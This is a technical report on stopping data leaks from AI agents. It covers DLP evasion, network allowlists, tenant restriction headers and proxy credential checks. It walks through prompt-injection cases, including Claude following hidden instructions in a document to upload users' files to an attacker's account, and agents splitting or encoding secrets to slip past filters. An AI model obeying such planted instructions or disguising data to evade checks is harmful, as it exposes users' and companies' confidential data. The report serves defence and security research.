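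Zach Lanier and Kelly Lum tested four commercial products and one open-source tool in 2014. Dark Reading's *Security Holes Exposed In Trend Micro, Websense, Open Source DLP* reports that they found no specific way to get data past the detection, but found ways to turn it off or change its rules. In Trend Micro's product, a malicious web page could exploit an administrator's browser to change the filter. They found no vulnerabilities in the Sophos products. Websense replied that the attack on its product required administrative rights and access to the local network.

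Two years later, Lanier and Lum (2016), in *The Kitchen's Finally Burned Down*, reported on four more products, whose names they withheld for legal reasons. One appliance, which they jokingly called hypothetical, had a support account with the same unprotected login key on every unit, much like the shared signing keys in some TLS interception products. Another product was so complex that they spent a long time on it and found very little. They concluded that evasion was inevitable, because some file formats are obscure and users can encrypt files. These reviews are at least ten years old and don't show how secure current products are. A company that puts DLP on an agent's proxy should still limit who can change the DLP rules and keep the agent from reaching the DLP product's administrative pages.

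### Limiting how much data can leave

Another approach is to measure how much new information is leaving instead of looking for sensitive data. Borders and Prakash argued in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* (2008) that DLP was effective against accidental and plain-text leaks but could never reliably recognize encrypted ones. Encrypting data hides its content but doesn't let a sender fit more of it into a request, so a limit on volume works whether or not the proxy can read the data.

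The size of a request is a poor measure, because most of it is predictable. The browser repeats the same headers each time, returns cookies that the server set earlier, and follows links that the server supplied. Borders and Prakash predicted each request from the earlier traffic and the rules of the web protocol, and counted only the differences:

1. For headers that normally stay the same, they counted the full size once and then only the changes.
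2. For a link on the previous page, they counted the information in the choice. Picking one of n links conveys at most log<sub>2</sub>(n) bits, so a click on a page with 64 links counts as 6 bits, however long the address is.
3. For a form, they ignored the field names and default values and counted what the user had entered or changed.
4. For a request that fit none of these rules, they counted how much it differed from recent requests to the same server.

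They tried this on six 30-minute browsing sessions. The count fell to between 0.3% and 6.0% of the raw size:

| Session | Raw size of requests | Possible new information | Average per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web mail | 619,661 bytes | 37,218 bytes | 73.3 bytes |
| Social networking | 1,404,251 bytes | 15,453 bytes | 13.2 bytes |
| Blog | 108,565 bytes | 351 bytes | 1.8 bytes |

The figure for the blog session was so low because all of its links were in the page's ordinary code. On other sites, scripts and advertisements created addresses that the method could not predict, so it counted them in full. *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, a later patent application by Borders, reports a similar result, in which the method discounted 98.5% of the bytes in real browsing traffic.

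Even the reduced amounts are large enough for a leak. Borders and Prakash equated the raw traffic of the social networking session with about 195,000 credit card numbers. By the same measure, the reduced amount could still hold about 2,100. They didn't count information that a sender could convey through the timing of requests, which is one of several hidden channels inside permitted traffic.

A limit of this kind could stop bulk theft through an agent that only reads documentation, since that agent's requests should contain little new information. It wouldn't stop the theft of a credential, such as those sent out in Anthropic's phishing exercise, because a key may be only a few dozen characters long. It would also do little for the sales agent, because a spreadsheet upload consists almost entirely of new information, and the amount is the same whichever account receives it.

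### When an agent alters the data

Disguising data takes a person skill and effort, but a prompt injection can make an agent do it immediately. Agents also transform data as part of their normal work, such as by summarizing a report, translating it, or converting it to another file type. If an agent then sends the result to the wrong place by mistake, a fingerprint of the original may not match it.

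In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often a hijacked agent sends data out. They asked an agent running Qwen2.5 7B, a small language model, to summarize a web page that contained hidden instructions to send a secret to the attacker's server. They ran 16 versions of the attack 30 times each. The versions varied in where the instructions appeared and whether the agent was told to send the secret whole or in pieces. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%) and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user looked normal, so checking the reply alone would have missed them.

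Sending the secret in pieces made each request look less suspicious, but the agent often failed to carry out the longer instructions. It contacted the server in 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when told to send the secret whole. Lan and colleagues conclude that splitting the secret gets past simple DLP. That is probably true of a filter that looks for a complete secret in a single request, but they tested their filters only on unsplit secrets.

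Those filter tests are also hard to interpret. One filter looked for telltale words and the other for random-looking strings, and no data got out in 30 runs with either. But while the agent tried to send the secret in every run without a filter, it tried in only 23% of runs with the word filter and in none with the string filter. A filter that acts only after the agent has made its request shouldn't change how often the agent tries. The paper suggests that the model altered the secret or avoided sending suspicious strings, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

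The overall leak rate is probably much higher than a company would see with a current model. Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy by placing the secret directly in the model's input and giving the model few instructions of its own. The results are better evidence that an agent can leak data while appearing to work normally than they are of how often this happens in practice.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested the outgoing check more directly. Their check blocks any request that contains a particular secret unless it is going to a trusted server. On unaltered text it stopped every leak, but they point out that their definition guaranteed this result, because they defined a leak as the secret going to an untrusted server, which is what the check blocks. It also raised no false alarms, but this was nearly guaranteed because the secret was a distinctive string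 that would never appear in harmless text.

In a separate, more informative test, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was told to send the secret either unchanged or in one of five altered forms, such as with separators added or in a standard encoding. Without a check, 56.7% of the attempts leaked the secret. A check for the literal secret lowered this only to 50.0%, because it stopped the unchanged secret but none of the altered forms.

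They then improved the check so that it reversed these alterations before looking for the secret, and no attempts got through. When they tried three forms that they hadn't prepared it for, 33.3% of the attempts leaked, all from one form that got through every time. The other two forms never leaked even without a check, so the result is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is. The test allowed the agent only one action per attempt, so it doesn't show what happens if an agent tries again after a refusal or spreads a secret over several requests.

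Checking data before the agent can alter it avoids some of these problems. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which is about a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends scanning everything that enters an agent, including the responses from its tools. Patterns and fingerprints are most likely to match at this point, and a company can use them to keep customer records away from an agent that doesn't need them. But it can't withhold the sales figures from the sales agent, which needs them to do its job.

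In both studies, a domain allowlist stopped every leak, whatever form the data took, because the proxy refused to connect to the attacker's server, which wasn't on the list. But both an allowlist and Rahman and Kim's check would let the secret through, even in plain text, if it were sent to an attacker's account on a trusted server.

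## Why did lists of allowed domains let data reach attackers' accounts?

In October 2025 and January 2026, outside researchers showed that an attacker could steal users' files by having Claude upload them to the attacker's account on an approved service. Both times, the data left through Anthropic's own domain.

### The October 2025 disclosure

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude's code interpreter, the sandbox where the chat version of Claude runs code, make network requests. The default network setting, "package managers only", limited these requests to a short list of domains, mainly sites that supply software libraries. Anthropic's help page, *Create and edit files with Claude*, describes this setting as a balance between functionality and security.

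Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as Embrace The Red, noticed that the first domain on the list was api.anthropic.com, where programs connect to Anthropic's models. Every customer's programs use that address, including an attacker's. Programs can also store files in a customer's account through it.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack in which a user asked Claude to summarize a document containing hidden instructions. Claude followed them, copied the user's latest chat conversation into a file, and uploaded it using the attacker's API key, so the file arrived in the attacker's account. Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, and an attacker could make several.

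Rehberger reported this on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. On October 30, after Rehberger published the attack, Anthropic told him that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* gives the same timeline.

The label affects the remedy. If the fault lies in the model, the remedy is to train it to ignore hidden instructions. Rehberger thought the fault lay in the default network settings, and recommended that the sandbox allow Claude to communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into leaking data, but it advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected.

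### The same flaw in Claude Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Two days later, the AI security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which showed that the same attack worked on Cowork. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but not fixed the flaw.

Cowork can read folders on the user's computer, so more was at risk than a chat conversation. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential real estate files and then gave Claude a document with hidden instructions. Claude uploaded a loan estimate, which included parts of Social Security numbers, to the attacker's account without asking for approval. That test used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting prompt injection, sent out customer records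 in the same way. PromptArmor doesn't give the number of attempts, so these tests show that the attack could work but not how often.

Anthropic had advised Cowork users to keep sensitive files out of its reach and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that this was too much to ask of people who aren't programmers. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, January 14, 2026) pointed out that Cowork's allowlist was meant to protect users from this kind of theft. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

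In May 2026 Anthropic published an account of a flaw that an outsider had reported in Cowork. The company didn't name the outsider, but the details match PromptArmor's report. By then Anthropic had changed Cowork to reject any key except the one issued for the session, much as Rehberger had suggested. It described this fix only for Cowork, so it is unclear whether the code interpreter received it too.

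Anthropic's October 2026 help page, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, says that Cowork tasks now run on Anthropic's servers instead of in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The page doesn't explain how the new arrangement checks which account a request uses.

### The missing check

The stolen file passed every check on its way out of Cowork:

- **Destination:** the proxy looked up the domain and found it on the allowlist.
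- **Server identity:** the connection led to Anthropic's real server, so the certificate was valid.
- **Credential:** Anthropic's server received a working key that belonged to a real customer.

No check compared the owner of the key with the user whose file was leaving. Anthropic's server couldn't make that comparison, because a request from Cowork looked the same as one from any other customer's program storing a file in that customer's own account. The system on the user's computer had the information to identify whose session it was, but its proxy checked only the destination.

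Cowork's protection for credentials didn't help either. Anthropic kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, so a hijacked agent couldn't steal them. But this attack didn't need them, because the attacker supplied a key along with the hidden instructions.

Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly", but also that its custom proxy was the part that failed. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the proxy applied its rule correctly but the rule did not depend on who owned the key.

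### An allowlist entry grants capabilities

An agent that can reach a domain can use every function available there. Cowork needed api.anthropic.com to work, but allowing that domain also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capabilities.

A reputable owner isn't enough to make a domain safe, since Anthropic's own product leaked data through Anthropic's own domain. A company reviewing its list of allowed domains also needs to know what each service lets people do and who can receive data through it. Both can change without any edit to the list, because an existing entry covers any function the service adds later.

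One response is to allow only the functions the agent needs. For example, a proxy that can read the path of a request could block file uploads to a service the agent uses only for answering questions. However, data may still leave through the functions that remain. Before he found the file storage function, Rehberger had considered sending the data as ordinary messages to the model through the attacker's account.

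Blocking functions is even less useful for the sales agent, whose job is to upload a spreadsheet. The company wants to allow one function on one account, but the allowlist entry permits every function on every account at that domain.

### Why other services have the same problem

Many online services serve all their customers from the same few domain names. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) goes through several domains that companies often approve for agents. The table adds Anthropic's domain for comparison.

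| Approved domain | Why an agent needs it | Where stolen data could go | Would a narrower domain entry help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm, a registry of JavaScript packages | To install software libraries | A package that the attacker can download | No |
| GitHub | To fetch code | A public repository | No |
| Google Docs | To read company documents | A form that the attacker created | No |
| All Amazon or Microsoft cloud addresses | To reach the company's own storage | Storage that the attacker rents | Yes, if the storage has its own address |
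| Anthropic's API | To use Claude | The attacker's Anthropic account | No |

Cloud storage is a partial exception because providers often give each customer's storage its own address. A company can therefore approve only its own storage by listing that exact address. A wildcard entry, which covers every address with the same ending, removes this protection because anyone can rent a matching address.

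Most services don't identify the customer in the domain name. Messaging services such as Slack handle requests from many companies' workspaces at a shared address. PromptArmor warns that any service that accepts data from authenticated users can be used to steal data if the attacker supplies the credential. Its guide describes these risks but doesn't report a test of each service, so the evidence is strongest for Anthropic's domain, where two sets of researchers demonstrated the theft.

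Coding agents tend to need many shared domains. Claude Managed Agents is a service that runs customers' agents in Anthropic's cloud. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* lists 36 hosts that a single setting for installing software opens in a restricted environment there. Some only supply downloads, but others, including GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and npm, let anyone open an account and publish material. Anthropic maintains the list and can change it, so a company that uses the setting doesn't fully control which domains it has approved.

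The problem is older than AI agents, since employees can also send files to a personal account on the cloud service their employer uses.

### Why the model couldn't close the gap

No data would have left if Claude had refused the hidden instructions, and sometimes it did refuse. Rehberger's attack on the code interpreter worked on his first try, but he then had trouble repeating it, partly because Claude treated a visible API key as suspicious, before he eventually found a version that worked. His experience suggests that the model could detect something wrong, though not reliably, contrary to Anthropic's later statement that there was nothing unusual for the model to catch in the Cowork case.

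Even a low failure rate leaves a risk when an attacker can try many times. If the 0.1% success rate for single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark applied to a malicious document that 10,000 agents read, about ten of them would follow its instructions.

Anthropic also reports figures for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The classifier stops about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. The miss rate of about 17% doesn't measure resistance to attackers, but it shows why Anthropic treats the classifier as one layer of protection inside a sandbox and not as a replacement for the sandbox.

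Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026 shows a different weakness. Claude sent out an employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, which had fooled one employee, so the result doesn't show how often phishing works or how Claude would respond to other prompts.

This is also consistent with the 0.1% benchmark figure. The benchmark tests prompt injection, where the model has a chance to detect that a document contains instructions its user never gave. In the exercise, the user gave the instructions. Anthropic points out that a human contractor would have done the same thing if given them.

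The prompt also nearly became a prompt injection. Anthropic's staff shared it on Slack to discuss the result, then someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the leak. The company could have kept the credentials where the agent couldn't read them, or blocked the transfer on the network. A domain allowlist could have blocked the transfer, unless the prompt had directed the data to an attacker's account on an approved service.

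Anthropic has kept working on its model safeguards. Its October 2026 help page describes training against prompt injection and classifiers that scan untrusted content, but warns that the chance of an attack is still "non-zero".

### When the real list is longer than the configured one

A company can review its allowlist carefully and still not know every domain its agent can reach. In April 2026, Pluto Security tested Claude Managed Agents with an allowlist that contained only GitHub's API. The access token for Anthropic's proxy, which Pluto found inside the sandbox, listed seven allowed hosts.

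Anthropic had added the other six:

- its main API, api.anthropic.com
- a test version of that API
- an internal store of software packages
- Sentry, a service that collects error reports
- two addresses for Statsig, a service for turning software features on and off

None of the six appeared in the settings the customer could retrieve. Any program in the sandbox could read the token, so a hijacked agent could have found out where it could send data.

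The most worrying addition is api.anthropic.com, the domain through which data had escaped from both the code interpreter and Cowork. But Pluto doesn't report trying to send data to another customer's account. The proxy decrypts traffic, so it may have been able to reject a key from another account. The test therefore shows that the list included hosts the customer hadn't chosen, but not that data could leak through them.

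Pluto's follow-up guide, *Securing Claude Managed Agents*, says the additions are expected because the sandbox has to communicate with Anthropic's own systems. It still advises customers to include them when they assess risks.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic still adds these hosts. According to its documentation from late November 2026, a restricted environment allows only the hosts a customer adds. The documentation doesn't mention extra hosts for the platform, but neither did the settings Pluto retrieved in April, and nobody appears to have published a new test. Customers can check by requesting each of the six hosts from inside the sandbox, since a refused request returns an error naming the blocked host, according to the documentation.

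The list can also allow more than a customer intends. In a restricted environment, Claude's web search and page-reading tools can use only sites on the allowlist, but code in the sandbox can reach those sites too. A company that adds a site so the agent can read it therefore also lets the agent's code send data there.

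## How do companies restrict cloud services to their own accounts?

Several large online services support tenant restriction, in which the company's proxy adds a header naming the allowed accounts and the service refuses all others. This can stop an agent from sending data to an attacker's account on an allowed domain, but some services check the account only at sign-in. An attacker who supplies a key or token may never need to sign in from the company's network. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms also offer a version that needs no header and can check who owns the storage receiving the data.

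### How the header works

Companies first used tenant restrictions to keep employees out of personal accounts at work, and Google's *Block access to consumer accounts* still describes that purpose.

For the sales agent's spreadsheet, a tenant restriction would work like this:

1. The agent's upload program sends its request, and the company's proxy decrypts it.
2. The proxy removes any tenant restriction header already in the request and adds its own, which lists the company's approved tenants.
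3. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to the storage service.
4. The service looks up which tenant the request's credential belongs to.
5. If that tenant is on the list, the service accepts the upload. Otherwise it refuses and returns an error.

The service makes the comparison because it can identify the credential's owner. The header gives the service a list of the accounts that the user's company approves. Anthropic's server had no such list in the attack on Claude Cowork.

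The proxy's logs can be misleading because the service, rather than the proxy, refuses the login. The firewall maker Fortinet tested Google's header by trying to log in to a personal Gmail account. Google refused the login, but the firewall recorded the traffic as accepted. A company may need to log the service's responses as well as its proxy's decisions to detect when an agent tries to use the wrong account.

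### Anthropic's tenant restrictions

Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a header that applies to the Claude website, the desktop app, API keys, and OAuth tokens, which let a program act for a logged-in user. API keys matter most here because the attacks on Claude's code interpreter and on Cowork both used a key from the attacker's account. Tenant Restrictions is available to Enterprise customers and to organizations on Console, Anthropic's developer platform.

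A company lists the ID of each organization it approves. The list can contain up to 500 organizations, split across up to 10 header lines because some proxies limit line length. The first line gives the number of lines to expect. If a line is missing, Anthropic rejects the request with error 400 (bad request). If the lines are correct but the account's organization isn't listed, the user gets error 403 and a message that network policy restricts access.

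Anthropic tells customers to have the proxy overwrite the header on every request. If the proxy added the header only when it was absent, a hijacked agent could supply its own list and the proxy would pass it on. In its guide to Claude for Government, a separate version for public agencies, Anthropic warns that adding a second header beside the agent's either bypasses the restriction or makes the request fail, depending on how the proxy combines the two. Administrators may not notice this mistake, because ordinary requests arrive without the header and still work.

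The government version has its own header, with a limit of 64 tenants, and checks it on every request as well as at sign-in. It rejects an empty or invalid header, so most configuration errors cause visible failures. But if the header is missing, no restriction applies.

A header like this could have blocked the January 2026 attack on Cowork, whose requests came from the user's computer and could have passed through a company proxy. It wouldn't have helped with the code interpreter, and wouldn't help with Cowork now, because a customer's proxy can't add the header to traffic that starts on Anthropic's servers.

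### How other services compare

The table is based on each provider's own documentation. "Sign-in" means the service checks the account when someone logs in or a program requests a token, but not each time the token is used.

| Service | What it checks | API keys and tokens | Who can use it | Documented gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Logins and requests made with a key or token | Covered | Enterprise plans and Console organizations | Traffic without the header |
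| Microsoft, version 1 | Sign-in | Checked when issued, not when used | Entra ID P1 or P2 licenses | Anonymous access, older sign-in methods, apps that reject the proxy's certificate |
| Microsoft, version 2, through a proxy | Sign-in | Checked when issued, not when used | Entra ID P1 or P2 licenses | Anonymous access, tokens from elsewhere |
| Google Workspace | Sign-in | Service accounts need their own entry; API keys not mentioned | Not stated | Services that don't require sign-in |
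| GitHub | Web, API and Git requests over HTTPS | Covered, with an exception for some reads | Enterprise Cloud with managed users | SSH, Codespaces, Pages, some automated jobs |
| Slack | Sign-in | Not mentioned | Business+ and Enterprise plans | None listed |
| ChatGPT | Access to workspaces on chatgpt.com | API not included | ChatGPT Enterprise | Use without logging in, apps that reject the proxy's certificate |

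#### Microsoft

Microsoft's Entra ID handles sign-ins for Microsoft 365 and for applications from many other companies. After a user signs in, it issues an access token, a temporary credential that the program attaches to its later requests. In version 1 of tenant restrictions, the proxy lists the permitted tenants in a header, and Entra ID issues tokens only for those tenants.

The proxy therefore has to decrypt only the traffic to Microsoft's sign-in addresses, which Microsoft says is usually far smaller than the traffic to its email and file services. This also limits the damage a poorly built proxy can do. But if an attacker obtains a token elsewhere and gives it to the agent, the agent doesn't need to sign in, so the check never happens.

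Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* describes a newer version that can also check tokens when programs use them. But a company that adds the header with its own proxy still gets only the sign-in check. It has to turn on a preview feature to get the additional protection on managed Windows devices, and that feature doesn't protect Chrome, Firefox or .NET programs such as PowerShell. The feature also does little to restrict an agent running scripts in a Linux container.

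Global Secure Access is a more promising option for agents. This Microsoft service carries a company's traffic and adds the header itself. According to the July 2026 text in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), it can also block tokens brought in from elsewhere, but so far only for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data.

Version 2 has other advantages even with an ordinary proxy. The header contains only the IDs of the company's tenant and of a policy stored with Microsoft, so header length no longer limits the number of approved tenants. The policy can also set different rules for particular users, groups and applications.

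Version 2 applies to service principals, which are accounts for programs instead of people. When it blocks one from signing in, the sign-in record appears only in the tenant the program tried to enter. If a hijacked agent tried to sign in to an attacker's tenant with a service principal, only the attacker would have Microsoft's record of the attempt, so the company would have to rely on its own proxy's logs.

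#### GitHub

GitHub's restriction covers more of what an agent does. GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available* (2025) announced it in September for companies with managed users, which are accounts the company creates and controls. A month later, GitHub's *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) raised the limit on approved enterprise accounts from one to 20.

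With the header in place, GitHub blocks personal access tokens that belong to users outside the approved enterprises, including tokens created on another network. Anonymous users can still read public code. A coding agent could therefore download a public library but couldn't use an attacker's personal token to upload anything.

Installation tokens, which identify an application instead of a user, are a partial exception. GitHub stops them from writing to outside accounts but not from reading there. The restriction also can't cover SSH, another way of connecting to GitHub, because SSH traffic doesn't carry web headers. GitHub advises companies to block SSH if they want to prevent access that way.

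Some employees need personal accounts to contribute to open-source projects. GitHub suggests giving them a separate network where the proxy doesn't add the header. A company could do the same for agents by running open-source work in a separate sandbox that has no access to confidential files.

GitHub also sells a version of its service that gives each customer its own subdomain. A domain filter can then distinguish the company's GitHub from everyone else's without decrypting traffic. This avoids the header and the risks of interception, unless the agent also needs the public site.

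#### Slack and ChatGPT

Slack requires two headers, one identifying the company and one listing the approved workspaces. It refuses sign-ins to any other workspace, but its guide doesn't cover programs that already have a token. Slack's list of API errors includes one for access "limited on the current network", but doesn't connect it to the headers. A company should test whether the restriction blocks existing tokens before relying on it to control an agent.

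OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* tells customers to add the header only on chatgpt.com. The header removes unapproved workspaces from the ones a user can open, and the user gets an error only if none are left. The header doesn't apply to OpenAI's API, which programs reach at a different address.

OpenAI's API has a similar-sounding control, the *IP allowlist*, which lets a customer specify up to 50 network addresses or ranges from which programs may call the API. This can stop a thief from using the customer's key elsewhere, but it doesn't stop an agent inside the company from using an attacker's key, because the attacker's account settings apply to that key.

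#### Access without an account

If a service accepts data from people who haven't signed in, there is no account to check against the list. Google warns that its header doesn't necessarily prevent anonymous access. The header may not stop data from reaching an attacker's Google form, one of the routes PromptArmor warned about, if the form accepts anonymous answers.

Microsoft's version 2 can block anonymous use of its forms, shared files and online meetings, but not when a company applies it through a proxy. ChatGPT also works without an account, and OpenAI advises companies to separately block the web addresses for logged-out use.

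### Cloud platforms that check who owns the storage

Checking whose credential a request uses can still miss a leak. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the owner of a storage bucket can let other people's accounts upload to it. AWS warns that a developer could set up a personal bucket that accepts uploads made with the company's credentials. Those uploads would pass a credential check even though the data was leaving the company.

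AWS can also check who owns the bucket. It groups a company's accounts into an organization with its own ID. If the company runs its agents in a virtual private cloud (VPC), which is a private network in AWS, it can send their requests to the storage service through a private connection called a VPC endpoint. A policy attached to the endpoint can require both the caller and the bucket to belong to the company's organization.

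The wording of the policy matters. AWS's *Perimeter overview* warns against a rule that only checks that the caller and the resource belong to the same organization. This would catch a company credential used on an outsider's bucket, but it would allow an attacker's credential to reach the attacker's own bucket, since those two also match:

| Credential | Bucket | Policy checks only the caller | Policy checks only that the two match | Policy names the company for both |
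|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's | Company's | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Company's | Attacker's | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Attacker's | Attacker's | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

An endpoint policy needs no header or intercepting proxy. AWS is the intended recipient of the request, so it can decrypt the request itself, and it already has a record of who owns the credential and the bucket. The company therefore doesn't have to install an extra root certificate in the agent's sandbox or protect a signing key.

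The policy applies only to requests that go through the endpoint. AWS also offers service control policies, which limit what a company's own credentials can do on any network. They can't replace the endpoint policy, because they don't apply to an attacker's credentials. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* adds that some AWS services don't support every type of control, and that companies still need detailed permissions inside the boundary.

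Companies often need exceptions because some AWS products keep files in buckets that AWS owns, and business partners may need to exchange data. AWS recommends that an exception for a partner name both the bucket and the partner's account number. If the partner deletes the bucket, someone else could create one with the same name, and an exception based only on the name would let data go to the new bucket.

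Google's equivalent is VPC Service Controls. A company draws a perimeter around its cloud resources, and by default Google allows traffic within the perimeter and blocks traffic to its cloud services that crosses the perimeter. For example, a file can be copied between two buckets only if both are inside. A company can try the rules in a "dry run" mode, which records what they would have blocked without blocking it.

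According to Google Cloud, the perimeter doesn't block other companies' services on the internet or cover every Google service. It also protects the contents of files more fully than metadata, such as bucket names. An agent that also uses GitHub or Slack would need separate controls for those services.

Google Cloud's *Configure organization restrictions* describes a similar header for Google's cloud platform. The proxy lists the approved organizations in the header, and Google Cloud refuses requests for resources that belong to any others. Unlike the Workspace header, which limits the accounts people can sign in with, this one limits whose resources they can reach, so it could block an upload to an attacker's bucket even if the agent used the company's own credential.

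### What these restrictions depend on

A header has no effect unless the service checks for it. Microsoft's documentation page *Configure Custom Headers* lists headers for seven services, and the YouTube header only sets how strictly to filter videos. The list doesn't include the package registry npm. If a service doesn't support such a header, the company has to block the domain, limit what the agent can do there, or use a proxy beside the agent to check the account.

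Every service also needs its own rule, because the headers differ in name, in the domains they apply to, and in how they identify customers. Google Workspace uses domain names, Claude uses organization IDs, and Microsoft's version 2 uses a policy ID. Cato Networks' *Managing Tenant Restrictions for SaaS Apps (Tenant Restrictions Policy)*, a guide from a company that sells such proxies, instructs customers to create a rule for each application and recommends checking the application's documentation for changes. If a company adds a service to its allowlist but forgets the tenant rule, the service accepts any account.

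The traffic also has to pass through something that adds the header or enforces the policy. Some managed browsers can add headers themselves. Microsoft Edge, for instance, has a setting that adds Google's header. But an agent may send requests with a script or a command-line tool, which a browser setting doesn't affect.

Even when a restriction works perfectly, data can leak inside an approved tenant, for example when an agent posts a confidential file where too many colleagues can read it.

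### Evidence that the restrictions work

No published independent test seems to measure how reliably tenant restriction headers stop leaks. Nearly everything known about them comes from the services that enforce them and the vendors whose proxies add them. Fortinet's test used another company's service, but it covered only one kind of login and didn't include an agent with an attacker's key.

There is slightly more outside evidence about the cloud platforms. Tracebit's *Breaching the data perimeter* reports that data in requests refused by an AWS endpoint policy could still reach an outsider through activity logs. AWS fixed the flaw on September 10, 2024. It shows that refusing a request doesn't always keep its contents from leaving, but a single flaw is not evidence of how often endpoint policies fail.

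The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VPC Service Controls* rates Google's perimeter as "significant" protection against the misuse of valid accounts. The center based this rating on expert judgment about what the feature is designed to do and didn't measure how many attacks it stops.

A company can at least test its own setup. Anthropic's guide for Claude for Government suggests the following checks, which would suit other services with small changes:

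1. **Does the restriction work?** Set the proxy's list to a valid tenant ID that the company doesn't own, then send a request using the company's own account. The service should refuse it with error 403.
2. **Does the proxy overwrite the header?** Keep that setting, but have the test program add its own header with the company's real ID. The result should still be 403. Error 400 means that both headers reached the service, and a successful request means that the service used the program's header.
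3. **Does normal work continue?** Put the real ID back in the proxy's list and send the request again. It should succeed.

For an agent, the company should run these tests inside the sandbox, with the agent's tools and types of credential. It should also try a token that it created on another network, using an outside test account. A service that checks only sign-ins could pass all three of Anthropic's tests and still accept that token.

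## How can an agent's proxy tie each request to the right account?

When a service doesn't restrict which accounts can be used, the company's proxy can. With session-token matching, the proxy rejects every request that lacks the credential issued to the agent's session. With credential injection, the agent holds no credential and the proxy adds the company's key to each request. Either design can keep the sales agent's spreadsheet out of an attacker's account on an approved service. But credential injection works only if the proxy also removes or rejects any key the agent supplies, and several current products don't document that step.

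### Session-token matching

Anthropic repaired Claude Cowork this way after researchers got it to upload a user's files with an attacker's API key. Anthropic put an intercepting proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine to handle traffic to its own API:

1. The virtual machine gets a separate token for the session, with fewer permissions than the user's own credentials. Revoking this token leaves those credentials working.
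2. When code in the virtual machine sends a request to Anthropic's API, the proxy decrypts it and checks the credential.
3. If the credential is the session's own token, the proxy forwards the request. It rejects any other key.

The proxy only has to recognize one token. It can treat every other key as foreign without finding out whether the key belongs to an attacker or to the user's personal account.

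Anthropic couldn't run this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as a request from any other customer's program. Inside the virtual machine, the proxy handles only one session's traffic, so it can determine which token should appear. But the proxy shares a machine with the code it has to control. According to Anthropic, only two of the virtual machine's six main protections would survive if the agent took full control of its operating system, because the other four run inside it. A proxy inside the virtual machine is vulnerable for the same reason.

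A proxy elsewhere can make the same check if it can tell which session sent each request. For sandboxes hosted by Vercel, the company's firewall can forward requests to a proxy that the customer runs, along with a signed token identifying the sandbox. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, suggests using this to enforce rules for individual users or sandboxes. A company could record which keys it issued to each sandbox and reject requests that use any other key, even when they are addressed to a service run by someone else.

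Cowork's proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch something from another address. A request with such a header could carry the right token and go to the right domain, but the server's own request to the other address wouldn't pass through the user's proxy. Because a web address can contain data, checking the token alone could let data leak through that second request.

Anthropic gives no test results for the repair. Cowork has since moved to Anthropic's servers, so the proxy may no longer exist in this form.

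Session-token matching lets the agent see the token, so a hijacked agent could try to pass it to an attacker, although the token's limited permissions would reduce the damage. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a stricter kind of token that works only with a private key. The agent signs each request with this key, and the signature covers details like the address and the time. Someone who stole only the token couldn't use it, but an attacker who controlled the agent could still make it sign requests.

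Another option is to tie the token to the place where the agent runs. Pluto Security tested this on Claude Managed Agents. When Pluto used the sandbox's network proxy token from a different container, the proxy rejected it.

### Credential injection

With credential injection, a hijacked agent has no key to steal. The sales agent's program sends its upload with a placeholder key or no key, and a proxy outside the sandbox supplies the real one. The storage service receives an ordinary request from the company's account.

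#### Systems that replace a placeholder

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes how this works in Claude Managed Agents:

1. The company stores a key in a vault and lists the hosts that may receive it.
2. The sandbox gets an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read, which contains a placeholder instead of the key.
3. The agent's program puts the placeholder in its request, where the key would normally go.
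4. As the request leaves, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key, provided the host is on the key's list.

If the agent sends the placeholder to any other host, the recipient gets a useless string. Anthropic warns in its API reference that if a company chooses "unrestricted" instead of listing hosts, the sandbox's general network policy is the only limit on where the secret can go.

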